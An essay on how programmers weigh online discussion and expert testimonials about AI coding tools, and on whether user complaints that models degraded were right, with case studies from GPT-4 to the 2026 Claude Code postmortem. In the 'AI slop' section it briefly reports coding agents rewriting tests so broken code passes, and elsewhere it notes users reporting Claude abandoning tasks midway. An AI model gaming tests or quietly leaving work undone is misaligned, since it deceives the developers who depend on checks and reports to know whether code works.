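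Later work limits how widely this result applies. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that fewer contacts help only when learning is hard, that is, when the group is small, each person gathers few results or the methods are nearly equally good. *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction* (Frey and Šešelja, 2020) changed several of Zollman's assumptions and found that the effect of the number of contacts depended heavily on the circumstances.

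A large forum is therefore unlikely to go wrong in this way about whether a popular model can write simple programs, because thousands of people test that in their daily work. The risk is greater for a small group of specialists, or for beliefs about a prompt phrase that makes only a slight difference. Zollman's simulation also leaves out the reporting bias that forums add, because its scientists report every result honestly.

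### Why platforms disagree about the main problem

Several recent studies counted the problems people discuss online. Their results differ a great deal, partly because people use different platforms for different reasons.

In the Visual Studio Code tracker, few people complain about hallucination, meaning output that is plausible but false. Rumriankit and colleagues collected 43,806 issues from January 2021 to early June 2026 and used a trained filter to narrow them to 25,227 that were more likely to be about AI. They labelled a sample by hand, and 169 of the labelled issues passed the filter. Of these, 2.4% (about four issues) were about hallucination, 49.1% about fixing bugs and 20.7% about productivity. An AI assistant helped produce the labels, and only one person checked them. With so few cases, the share of hallucination issues could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 6%.

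This figure is a share of issues, so it doesn't measure how often the models hallucinate. People open issues when they want Microsoft to fix the editor, for example because they can't sign in or their chat window has frozen. When the assistant invents a function, they will more often correct the code and move on. Rumriankit and colleagues warn that surveys and issue trackers capture different parts of programmers' experience and can't replace each other.

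On Reddit, a collection of discussion forums, wrong answers are much more prominent. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, analysed 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments about seven families of chatbots and sorted the risks users mentioned into seven categories from a US government framework. The most common was "Valid and Reliable", which covers hallucinations and other failures to do the job. That category is broad, and the sample favours complaints that other users had already found interesting, because the researchers collected top-ranking posts. Secondary concerns varied by product, and included privacy for Gemini and security for Claude. These differences may reflect the models, their users or the news about them.

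A programmer who reads only the issue tracker could therefore conclude that AI tools mostly suffer from crashes and sign-in problems, while one who reads only Reddit could conclude that they mostly give bad answers. Both could be right about what people on their platform discuss.

Platforms also differ in how often their users raise concerns about the same tool. In *Security Concerns in Generative AI Coding Assistants*, Díaz Ferreyra, Gurupathi and colleagues (2026) looked for comments about Copilot that raised concerns about security, privacy or trust. They found 20 among 2,227 comments (0.9%) on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programming problems, and 170 among 3,667 (4.6%) on Hacker News, a discussion site for technology news. On Reddit they found 193 among 8,349 (2.3%), but they used a narrower keyword filter there, so that figure may be too low to compare with the others.

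The rules and habits of each site probably explain much of this difference. People on Stack Overflow mostly ask how to solve a specific problem, and the few relevant comments there were usually neutral and corrected a particular piece of code. Hacker News users often cited research and news, and discussed wider dangers such as someone planting malicious code in the public material Copilot learns from. Comments on Hacker News and Reddit were mostly negative, but the researchers had kept only comments that raised concerns, so the tone is weak evidence of what users thought of Copilot overall.

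The search term can influence the results even more than the platform does. For *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) searched Hacker News and three Reddit forums in September 2025 for the exact phrase "AI slop", meaning low-quality content mass-produced with AI. They analysed 1,154 posts and found at least one of their 15 themes in 978 of them. Programmers described a team of six reviewers facing 30 proposed changes a day, and agents that rewrote tests so that broken code would pass. Maintainers of open source projects such as curl have had similar trouble with AI-written bug reports.

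People who use the phrase "AI slop" already have a low opinion of what they are describing. Baltes and colleagues also excluded one discussion because it was about successful uses of AI and didn't treat slop as a problem. That makes sense in a study of complaints, but the posts therefore can't show how often AI-written code is bad. The researchers acknowledge this and don't claim that their counts apply to programmers in general.

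People blamed the limits of the tools for the problem in 227 posts, but they blamed incentives and company pressure to produce more, faster, in 256. Much of the complaint is therefore about how people use AI, which a better model wouldn't necessarily change.

The posts also suggest a selection effect in code review. Reviewers said they recognised AI-written code by signs such as emojis in the comments, long-winded explanations and a large amount of code at once. AI-written code that a programmer had carefully tidied up would show few of these signs, so reviewers might take it for human work. They would then judge AI-written code mostly by the careless examples.

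### Does online discussion change how people use AI?

Programmers interviewed by Cheng and colleagues said that reading online discussions changed how they used AI coding tools. One had read that Kite was weak in some languages and decided to stick to a single language. Another spent more time checking Copilot's code after following a discussion of a security breach. These are their own explanations, and they might have made the same changes after bad experiences of their own.

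Experiments can separate the effect of a message from the effect of experience. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 US adults to watch no video or one of three videos under five minutes long, which presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things. Those who saw the companion video averaged 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else.

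Beliefs about a model's mind are distinct from beliefs about its reliability. People who had seen the companion video trusted the models' output less (4.31) than those who had seen the tool video (4.77), and the other two groups were in between. People who had seen the tool or machine video were also more confident than those who had seen no video that they could get a language model to do what they wanted, although none of them had practised.

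Nine months later, the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 people and added a test of behaviour. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contained a contradiction. The companion video again made people attribute more mental capacities to language models, but the videos had a more limited effect on how often participants accepted Theta's answers. Mainly, people who had seen the machine video were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves.

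The participants had no special knowledge of AI or computer science and saw one short video about the nature of language models. A programmer on a forum may read dozens of posts by colleagues about the exact tool they use, which could influence them more. But the programmer also sees every day what the tool does, and code that fails to run may matter more than anything they read.

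## How much should an expert's testimonial count?

A single post by a respected programmer can reach more people than a long forum thread. On 3 January 2026, Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, wrote on X that her team had been trying since the previous year to build software to coordinate several AI agents. She had described the problem to Claude Code, and "it generated what we built last year in an hour" (quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, 2026). PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that the post had 5.4 million views within hours, and quoted someone who claimed that everyone was dropping Gemini, Google's own model, for coding. Few readers could inspect the code, so they had to decide how much to trust Dogan's account.

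### How two well-known verdicts changed

Dogan had limited the claim from the start. She called the result an imperfect toy version, based on existing ideas and built from a three-paragraph prompt. The next day, according to The Decoder's *Google engineer says Claude Code built in one hour what her team* (2026), she added that Google had built several versions over the year, each with tradeoffs, and that none had clearly won. She said a coding agent given the best surviving ideas could produce a decent toy version in about an hour, but that what she had built "isn't production grade".

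Claude Code therefore did different work in an hour than Dogan's team did in a year. The team had spent the year learning which designs were worth building, and Claude Code started from some of those ideas. The narrower claim is still informative, because Dogan hadn't gone into depth about design choices in the prompt and was surprised by the quality of the result.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later directed AI at Tesla, reversed his opinion of coding agents within about three months. In October 2025, just after releasing nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines for building a small chatbot, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that agents were "not net useful" for the project (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). He said they had misread his unusual code, bloated it and used outdated functions. Fortune (2025) quoted his harshest line, "It's slop".

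In the same interview, Karpathy said he used Claude and OpenAI's Codex every day. He found agents good at routine code. They had also helped him rewrite one component in Rust, a language he knew less well. In that case, he fully understood the original and had tests for the new version. His remark that agents "just don't work" was about using them in place of an employee or intern. Willison noticed this at the time and argued that coding agents, in the narrower sense of models that run tools in a loop, had already arrived.

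By January 2026 Karpathy was using agents for most of his programming. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he did about 80% of his coding by hand in November, and that agents did about 80% of it in December. He still advised people to "watch them like a hawk", because agents made subtle conceptual errors, built on wrong assumptions without checking them and wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. In February he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a post that Willison (2026) also recorded. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* reports that in another interview that year Karpathy called the earlier tools "kind of helpful".

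These statements conflict less than the headlines suggest. The Decoder summed up Karpathy's October verdict as "calling AI agents useless", although he was using them daily.

Several things may have changed between October and January, and Karpathy's posts can't show how much each one mattered. He credited the models, which he thought had crossed a threshold of coherence in December. But nanochat was also an unusually hard project for agents, and he may have become better at using them. In late December he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer" (Business Today, 2025). In *A Year Of Vibes*, Armin Ronacher (2025), another experienced programmer, recalls announcing in June 2025 that he now used Claude Code "almost entirely hands-off". That was half a year before Karpathy's threshold, which suggests that when agents began to work depended partly on who was using them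 and for what.

### How a novice can judge an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how novices can choose between experts who disagree, if they don't trust their own opinions on the subject enough to judge by them. Jurors face a similar problem when two eyewitnesses disagree, but they can at least find out whether each witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. Goldman, a philosopher, looked for comparable checks on people who claim special knowledge, and listed five sources of evidence:

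- the experts' arguments
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by third parties, including credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records.

A novice usually can't check an expert's arguments directly. In Karpathy's main example of a failure, agents kept trying to use a standard component to coordinate eight graphics chips, although he had written his own. An experienced programmer can assess that example, but a lawyer deciding whether to buy a coding tool can't. Goldman suggests novices can still learn from how a debate goes. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages to, the first probably knows more. Speed and polish are weaker signs, because a skilled debater can have both without knowing the subject. A post on X seldom leads to a proper debate, but an interview can draw out more of the argument. When Patel asked about a dismissive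 tweet, Karpathy's answer included the cases where agents had helped.

Agreement from other experts counts only to the extent that they formed their opinions separately. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. To see why they add nothing, suppose expert X makes a claim and expert Y agrees. Under Bayes' rule, a novice who has already taken X's opinion into account should multiply the odds that the claim is true by

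P(Y agrees | X claims it and it is true) / P(Y agrees | X claims it and it is false).

If Y would repeat X's claim just as readily in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a new coding agent is better than the old one, and then an expert says it is better. If the expert would say this 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the reader's estimate should rise to 80%. If a second, equally accurate expert tests the agent separately and agrees, the estimate should rise to 94%. If the second endorsement instead comes from a follower who repeats the first expert's opinion half the time, whether or not it is true, the estimate should stay at 80%.

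Much agreement falls between these cases. In the December post, Karpathy also wrote that failing to get a large boost from the new tools felt like a "skill issue". Manrubia (2025) quoted that line with approval in *Back to the starting line*, two days after Business Today's report. He also remembered being amazed by ChatGPT in 2022 and by its effect on productivity in 2023, so his agreement rests partly on his own experience.

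In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's principle about followers doesn't always hold. It may fail, for example, because followers choose whom to follow. If programmers tend to follow people whose earlier advice worked for them, a large following is some evidence of good judgement.

An expert's interests are often easier to discover than their accuracy. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Karpathy announced on 19 May 2026 that he was joining Anthropic, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). Three weeks later, Willison recorded Karpathy's comment on Claude Fable 5 that "working software increasingly comes out on a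 tap". Readers have reason to give that comment less weight than his praise in February, when he didn't work for the company. Dogan, by contrast, had little to gain from praising a competitor, because she was responsible for the service that lets programmers build on Gemini.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Most people can't predict an eclipse, but they can see whether one happens and so learn whose predictions come true. In the same way, someone who can't program can see whether a finished program runs, though not whether it is secure or easy to maintain.

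Dogan has said that in 2022 she didn't believe that what AI coding tools could do by 2024 was practical for a global product, and that in 2023 she thought the level they reached at the end of 2025 was five years away. Those underestimates are a reason to be cautious about any prediction she makes of what agents won't be able to do, but they are weak evidence about how well she judges code in front of her.

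The same distinction limits a more general criticism of experts. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts have much the same cognitive biases as novices and that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts such as Karpathy's estimate that agents would need a decade to work like employees, which he said "just feels like a decade to me", but a weaker reason to doubt his account of what agents did to code he had written.

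### Three kinds of expertise

Credentials are harder to apply, because they often certify a different skill from the one a testimonial depends on. Dogan's job title is good evidence of skill in designing and writing software. Judging a coding agent also requires skill with the tool, and saying how much it helps requires skill in measuring its effect.

People with skill in the field can tell a good result from one that only looks good. This is why Dogan advised sceptics to try agents in an area they know well, "where you can be the judge of the artifacts". Skill with the tool affects how good the results are. In the December post, quoted in Ramblings of Software Craftsman's *Karpathy* (2026), Karpathy listed prompts, memory, permissions and workflows among the many things programmers now had to master. He had been programming for roughly two decades and still felt behind. An expert programmer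 who is new to agents may therefore underrate them, while a skilled user of agents who can't program may miss their mistakes and overrate them.

Boris Cherny created Claude Code, and few people know it better. The Decoder reports that his main tip in January 2026 was to give Claude a way to verify its own work, which he said doubles or triples the quality of the result. The advice may well be good, but knowing how to get good work from a tool isn't enough to establish whether the improvement is threefold or 20%. That requires a fair comparison, a suitable range of tasks and a count of failures. Similarly, Dogan was well qualified to judge the code, but her first post compared an hour of building with a year of exploration, which was a poor way to measure the time saved.

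### Why committed users can be more certain than builders

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that the people closest to a technology do not necessarily trust it most. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), he studied the history of nuclear missile guidance, including how people came to believe claims about the missiles' accuracy. The resulting idea, the certainty trough, compares how uncertain three groups are about a technology. People who produce the knowledge about it are fairly uncertain, because they know its weak points. People who are committed to the technology but only use that knowledge are the least uncertain, which puts them at the bottom of the trough on a graph of uncertainty. Outsiders and supporters of rival technologies are the most uncertain.

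Stapleton (2015), in *Do Academics Doubt Their Own Research?*, quotes MacKenzie's later remark that producers are relatively uncertain "about matters such as reliability, safety or predictability of the technology". Collins and Pinch similarly observe in *The Golem at Large* that people with more direct experience of a dispute in science or technology are often less sure who is right.

The evidence for the trough is suggestive but imprecise. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) based the curve on several pieces of research but drew it schematically, so it can't show how much more certain committed users are or how often the pattern occurs.

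Myanna Lahsen studied climate modellers through interviews and by observing them at work with other atmospheric scientists. She found it hard to separate the producers of models from their users, partly because several groups contributed to each model. Modellers were also sometimes less able than some users to identify their models' shortcomings, which challenges the assumption that producers are always the best judges of what they make.

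Both problems arise with AI. Anthropic hired Karpathy to help start a team that uses Claude to speed up research on training Claude, so its members are both builders and committed users. A lawyer may notice failures in contract work that nobody at the company has seen. Builders may also keep their doubts private. Stapleton suggests that academics change their minds more often than their public statements show, and employees with a product to sell have an extra reason to keep quiet. The trough is still a useful warning about people who have reorganised their work around an agent and rarely test it, because their confidence may come more from commitment than from evidence.

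### When a testimonial is strong evidence

A testimonial is strongest when the speaker has checked the output, reports failures too, names the version and has no stake in the verdict. Checking the output and reporting failures matter because a reader learns little from praise unless the speaker would probably have withheld it from a bad tool. Suppose an enthusiast would praise a new agent 95% of the time if it were good and 80% of the time if it weren't, while a stricter reviewer would praise it 60% of the time if it were good and 10% if it weren't. If a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the agent is good, the enthusiast's praise raises that to 54%, while the reviewer's raises it to 86%.

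The version an expert used matters because one company's products can differ greatly. In an April 2026 post quoted by Willison, Karpathy contrasted OpenAI's free voice mode, which failed at very simple questions, with its best paid Codex model, which could spend an hour restructuring an entire code base. Willison explained that the voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model.

One of Karpathy's later testimonials meets most of these conditions. According to O’Shei's *Coding agents compress messy ETL into a single shift* (2026), he spent seven hours in November 2026 using Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code to build a map of the United States with public data from 31 federal agencies. Karpathy reported that Claude had dropped a few states and territories without saying so. He had a stake by then, but that makes his report of a failure more credible. He may still have missed errors, because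 a wrong figure for one county is harder to see on a map than a missing state. O’Shei points out that checking every such figure in 45,000 lines of generated code remains difficult.

| Testimonial | How the speaker judged the result | Failures reported | Version named | Possible stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy on nanochat, October 2025 | Against code he had written | Yes, with examples | Products only | Co-founded OpenAI, which makes Codex |
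| Dogan on agent software, January 2026 | Against her team's earlier work | Yes, a "toy version" | Product only | Worked for a competitor of Anthropic |
| Karpathy on the US map, November 2026 | Noticed missing states | Yes | Claude Opus 5.5 | Had joined Anthropic |

Even a testimonial that meets every condition doesn't provide a success rate. One verified success proves that the model can do the task in that setup. If that was the only attempt, it rules out success rates below 5% at 95% confidence, but it rules out much less if many people tried and only the successes became public. If the true success rate is 1% and 500 people each try once, there is about a 99% chance that at least one succeeds.

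One success is enough for some purposes. A correct proof of an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős settles it, however many attempts failed first. But a company that wants to let an agent change its software unsupervised needs to know how often the agent fails.

Some testimonials include counts and tests that other people can check. In March 2026 Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, used a coding agent to speed up Liquid, the company's open source software for web page templates. According to Willison, the agent ran about 120 experiments, which led to 93 saved changes and a 53% improvement on benchmarks. The project had 974 automated tests to catch changes that broke something. Other programmers can run the same tests and benchmarks, so they don't have to rely on Lütke's judgement or motives. But 93 out of 120 isn't a success rate, because one experiment can lead to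 several changes or none. Willison thinks the work would have been impossible without such thorough tests, so programmers with few tests shouldn't expect the same result.

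## Are users right when they say a model has got worse?

People have complained that almost every widely used language model "got dumber" after its release, as Chen, Zheng and Zhu note in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). Some of these complaints were right. Anthropic confirmed faults that users had noticed in September 2025 and April 2026. In other cases nobody found a fault, and Chen, Zheng and Zhu show that people can become harder to please while the models stay the same.

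### Five explanations and what they predict

A wave of complaints can have at least five causes, and more than one can be at work at once.

| Explanation | What happens | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Changed weights | The company retrains the model, or puts another model behind the same name | The same prompts give different results from a certain date, in every product that uses the model |
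| Changed serving or harness | The company changes the systems that run the model, or its instructions, memory or effort level | The problem affects some products or software versions and not others, and undoing the change cures it |
| Harder tasks | Users give the model more ambitious work | The model still succeeds on the old tasks |
| Rising standards | Users expect more, or notice more flaws | Users reject answers they once accepted, and judge all unchanged models more harshly, but rank them in the same order |
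| More complaining | More people use the model, or users become more willing to post | Complaints rise, but the failure rate on a fixed set of tasks doesn't |

Users often allege that a company has made a model worse on purpose. This is a claim about the company's motive for one of the first two changes, so it needs separate evidence.

Users can sometimes tell for themselves whether the harness or the model has changed. In *Latest update broke output limits, confirmed by downgrade*, a post on Google's AI developer forum, a programmer describes an editor that had begun to cut off long answers. The problem disappeared when the programmer went back to the previous version, returned with the update, and disappeared again after a second downgrade. The model and the prompts stayed the same throughout, so the update very probably caused the problem.

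### ChatGPT in 2023

By July 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4, the best model then available in ChatGPT, had got worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) seemed to prove them right in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They compared the March and June versions of both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5, which OpenAI offered to programmers as fixed snapshots. One task was to decide whether a number was prime.

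In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to the first version of the paper. All 500 numbers in its test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have got full marks. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", while the June version almost always guessed "composite". They thought that neither version could really do the task and that only the guess had changed.

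They distinguished capability from behaviour. A model gets its capabilities mostly from its first and most expensive stage of training, which companies don't repeat. Later, cheaper training, called fine-tuning, affects which of those capabilities the model shows in response to a given prompt. Companies fine-tune often, so a model's behaviour can change a lot while its capabilities stay about the same.

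Chen, Zaharia and Zou's revised paper, from October 2023, adds 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The results mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor's account of GPT-4's June version, which got nearly all the composites right but only about 2% of the primes. The March version did better than they suggested, getting about 98% of the primes and 70% of the composites right. Much of this difference is because Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with small factors, which are the easiest to recognise.

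The June version had also stopped following the instruction to think step by step. Given that instruction, the March version wrote an average of 638 characters and the June version about four characters. The instruction raised the March version's accuracy by 24.4 percentage points and the June version's by 0.1. A user who relied on it would have seen a real decline, even if the model could still do as well with a different prompt.

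The results for code depend heavily on what a user counts as acceptable. On 50 easy problems, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running. Once Chen, Zaharia and Zou removed the marks, 70% of the June version's programs were correct, up from 52% for the earlier version. A company whose software ran GPT-4's output directly would have found the June version much worse, while someone copying code out of a chat window might have found it better.

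James Zou, a co-author of the paper, told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse. Simon Willison (2023) was sceptical of the complaints at the time and thought it more likely that people were seeing more of GPT-4's flaws as the novelty wore off. But he criticised OpenAI for changing its models without release notes, which left users unable to check.

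### The "winter break" of December 2023

Late in 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy and was refusing to finish tasks. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints and said the behaviour "certainly isn't intentional", according to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* Some users suggested that the model had learned from its training text that people slow down in December. ChatGPT's instructions included the date, so the time of year could in principle have affected its responses.

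This theory was unusual because anyone could test it. Rob Lynch, a programmer, gave GPT-4 Turbo the same coding task in every run, telling it in half the runs that it was May and in the other half that it was December. He reported an average answer length of 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, a drop of about 5%, with 477 answers for each month. According to a standard statistical test, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was less than one in a million.

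Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, pointed out that Lynch's test assumes a normal distribution, which the lengths of ChatGPT's answers don't follow (DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*). This probably mattered little with 477 answers in each group. A more serious problem for Lynch's result is that Arawjo still couldn't reproduce it with a sample of 240, according to his update quoted in Science Times (2023). If that means 240 answers for each date, and the effect was as large as Lynch's figures imply, Arawjo had roughly a 95% chance of finding it.

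Even a successful replication wouldn't have explained the complaints. Users said that ChatGPT left work undone, and an answer that is 5% shorter can still be complete. The theory's failure doesn't show that the users were wrong, because ChatGPT could have started leaving more work undone for another reason.

### Claude in 2024 and 2025

Users made similar complaints about Claude in 2024, and Anthropic denied changing the model. The company has long said that it doesn't alter a model's weights after release without changing the version number, but this rules out only the first of the five explanations.

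In 2025, users' complaints about Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to have a technical cause. From 25 to 28 August, the model gave some users worse answers, badly formed responses and errors in tool use. Anthropic traced the problems to an upgrade of its inference stack, the software that runs the model and delivers its answers, and reversed the upgrade after 56.5 hours. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, found the case notable because such complaints are often unfounded.

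Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reports two more faults, which came to light in September. One affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and became more common in the last week of that period. The other affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality on purpose because of demand, and thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the faults.

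The first of these faults lasted a month. It affected few requests initially, so most users would have had normal results while a minority had good reason to complain. Each group could easily have concluded that the other was mistaken.

### The Claude Code complaints of 2026

The best-documented dispute began in early 2026, when users of Claude Code reported that it abandoned tasks midway, ignored instructions and made more mistakes. On 2 April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD, filed a long complaint on GitHub, where Anthropic takes bug reports. She wrote that Claude Code could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. VentureBeat (2026) reports that she supported this with an analysis of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file).

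A GitHub user called benvanik (2026) posted an analysis with the same counts, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it from one user's logs. These are some of its main measures:

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per file edited | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
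| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The analysis also estimates that the typical length of Claude's reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before acting, had fallen 67% by late February.

This is much better evidence than a remark that Claude "feels worse", because it counts the same behaviours over two months. Its main weakness is that the user's work also changed. In February the user ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project. In March the user ran five to ten or more at a time, across ten projects. Some of the extra interruptions may reflect harder work, or one person supervising too many agents. The baseline is also short, and it starts on 30 January, before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, so part of it presumably describes an earlier model.

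A user's script that caught phrases such as "good stopping point" fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. This striking figure is weaker evidence of decline than it looks, because the user wrote the script in response to such incidents, adding each phrase after Claude had used it. A low count for the earlier period was therefore to be expected.

Others described the evidence less carefully. On 7 April a popular post on X claimed that someone had measured Claude to be 67% "dumber". That figure matches the estimated fall in the length of Claude's reasoning, which doesn't measure how often Claude was right.

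On 12 April, BridgeMind, which runs a hallucination test called BridgeBench, announced that Opus 4.6's accuracy had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, and its rank from second to tenth. BridgeMind called this proof that Anthropic had "nerfed" the model, a gaming term for deliberately weakening something. Paul Calcraft, an independent software and AI researcher, replied that the first result came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks common to both, the model's score had fallen from 87.6% to 85.4%. Most of that drop came from a single task that BridgeMind hadn't repeated, so it could easily be chance. The comparison was therefore no evidence of a large decline, though it couldn't rule out a small one.

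### Anthropic's first replies

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, answered Laurenzo on GitHub and copied the reply to Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny. He thanked her for the analysis but disputed its main conclusion. He wrote that an update had hidden Claude's reasoning from users without changing how much reasoning Claude did. He suggested that Claude might have misread its own logs because the reasoning was missing from them.

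That couldn't explain the 67% drop, because the analysis dates the drop to before reasoning began to disappear from the logs in early March. Cherny offered two other causes. On 9 February, Anthropic had introduced "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how long to reason. In early March, it had lowered Claude Code's default effort level from high to medium. Only the first change came early enough to affect the February figures.

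Cherny said that Anthropic had announced the new effort level in a pop-up window and that users could change it back. Many hadn't noticed. One programmer replied on Hacker News that they learned of the change only after the quality of Claude's work "nosedived", and that they lost perhaps a day as a result. They had since set the effort to maximum and hadn't had a terrible session.

Other users said they already used high effort and still had problems. Cherny read five transcripts from one of them. In the turns where Claude had made things up, such as a list of software packages, it had done no reasoning, while the turns with long reasoning were correct. He suggested turning adaptive thinking off. The user did so but soon reported further poor results.

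On X, Cherny replied "This is false" to the claim that Anthropic had secretly weakened Claude Code. His colleague Thariq Shihipar said on 11 April that the company had found no evidence for the strongest claims about quality.

### What the April postmortem found

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes in the harness.

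| Change | Introduced | Undone or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Fault that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the effort level because Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In its tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and was much faster on most tasks. Users could raise the level, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. The company now says the change was the wrong tradeoff.

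The second change was a programming error. Claude Code normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that Claude can see why it made each edit. Anthropic also stores recent conversations in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper, but idle conversations drop out of the cache. To make restarting cheaper, engineers decided that Claude Code should delete the old reasoning once when a user came back after more than an hour.

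The error deleted the old reasoning again at every later turn. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of a task, even the reasoning for that task disappeared. Claude kept working with less and less record of why, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions also meant that requests no longer matched the cached conversation, so each one cost more. Anthropic believes this is why some users reported reaching their usage limits sooner.

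The third change added an instruction to the system prompt, the text that the harness gives the model before the user's request. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic told it to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Combined with other prompt changes, this instruction made the model's code worse.

Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" but that the models themselves were not the cause. The API, which other companies' software uses to send requests directly to Claude, was unaffected.

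The postmortem doesn't account for everything that users reported. In the log analysis, the number of files Claude read per edit had already fallen from 6.3 to about 3 by late February, before the first of the three changes, and it fell to about 2 in March. Adaptive thinking or the user's changing work could explain the first, larger fall, but the postmortem lists neither. Users of Cursor, a different programming tool, also complained that Opus 4.6 had got worse, in a thread called *Is Opus 4.6 broken?* None of Anthropic's three changes should have affected them. Cursor may have had a fault of its own, or its users may have read the complaints about Claude Code and begun to see the same signs.

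### Why Anthropic's tests missed the problems

Anthropic began looking into the complaints in early March but at first couldn't tell them from normal variation in feedback. Each change affected a different group of users at a different time, so the combined effect looked like a vague and inconsistent decline. Neither the company's tests nor its employees' use of Claude Code initially reproduced the problems.

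The reasons differed from one change to the next. Tests had detected the effect of lower effort, but Anthropic judged it small enough to accept. The average results may have hidden a larger loss for people like Laurenzo, whose projects needed long reasoning.

The deletion error got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and employees' everyday use. It occurred only in sessions that someone had left idle for over an hour, and a typical test doesn't include such a pause. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find. One, run only inside the company, changed how Claude Code queued messages. The other changed how it displayed reasoning, and happened to suppress the error in most sessions, even when employees tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

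The instruction about length had passed several weeks of testing. After the complaints, Anthropic ran wider tests in which it removed individual lines of the system prompt, and one of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. An individual user would be unlikely to notice so small a difference, so the instruction probably explains few of the complaints by itself.

Anthropic has since promised to have more of its employees use the same version as the public, to test every change to the system prompt on a broad range of tasks, and to introduce risky changes gradually.

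### Did Anthropic make Claude worse on purpose?

Many users believed that Anthropic had weakened Claude to save computing power, and some called it "AI shrinkflation", after the practice of selling less of a product at the same price. They had some grounds for suspicion. Demand for Claude was growing very fast, and the service had had outages. On 26 March, Anthropic announced that many subscribers would use up their allowance faster at busy times, and that about 7% of users would reach limits they wouldn't have reached before. Anthropic was also testing a larger model, Mythos, which users suspected of taking computing power from Claude Code.

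Anthropic has repeatedly denied the charge. It wrote in the postmortem that "we never intentionally degrade our models", and it told Axios that the lower effort level had nothing to do with a shortage of computing power or with Mythos. It admitted to Fortune that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, but attributed the faults to specific technical causes (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*).

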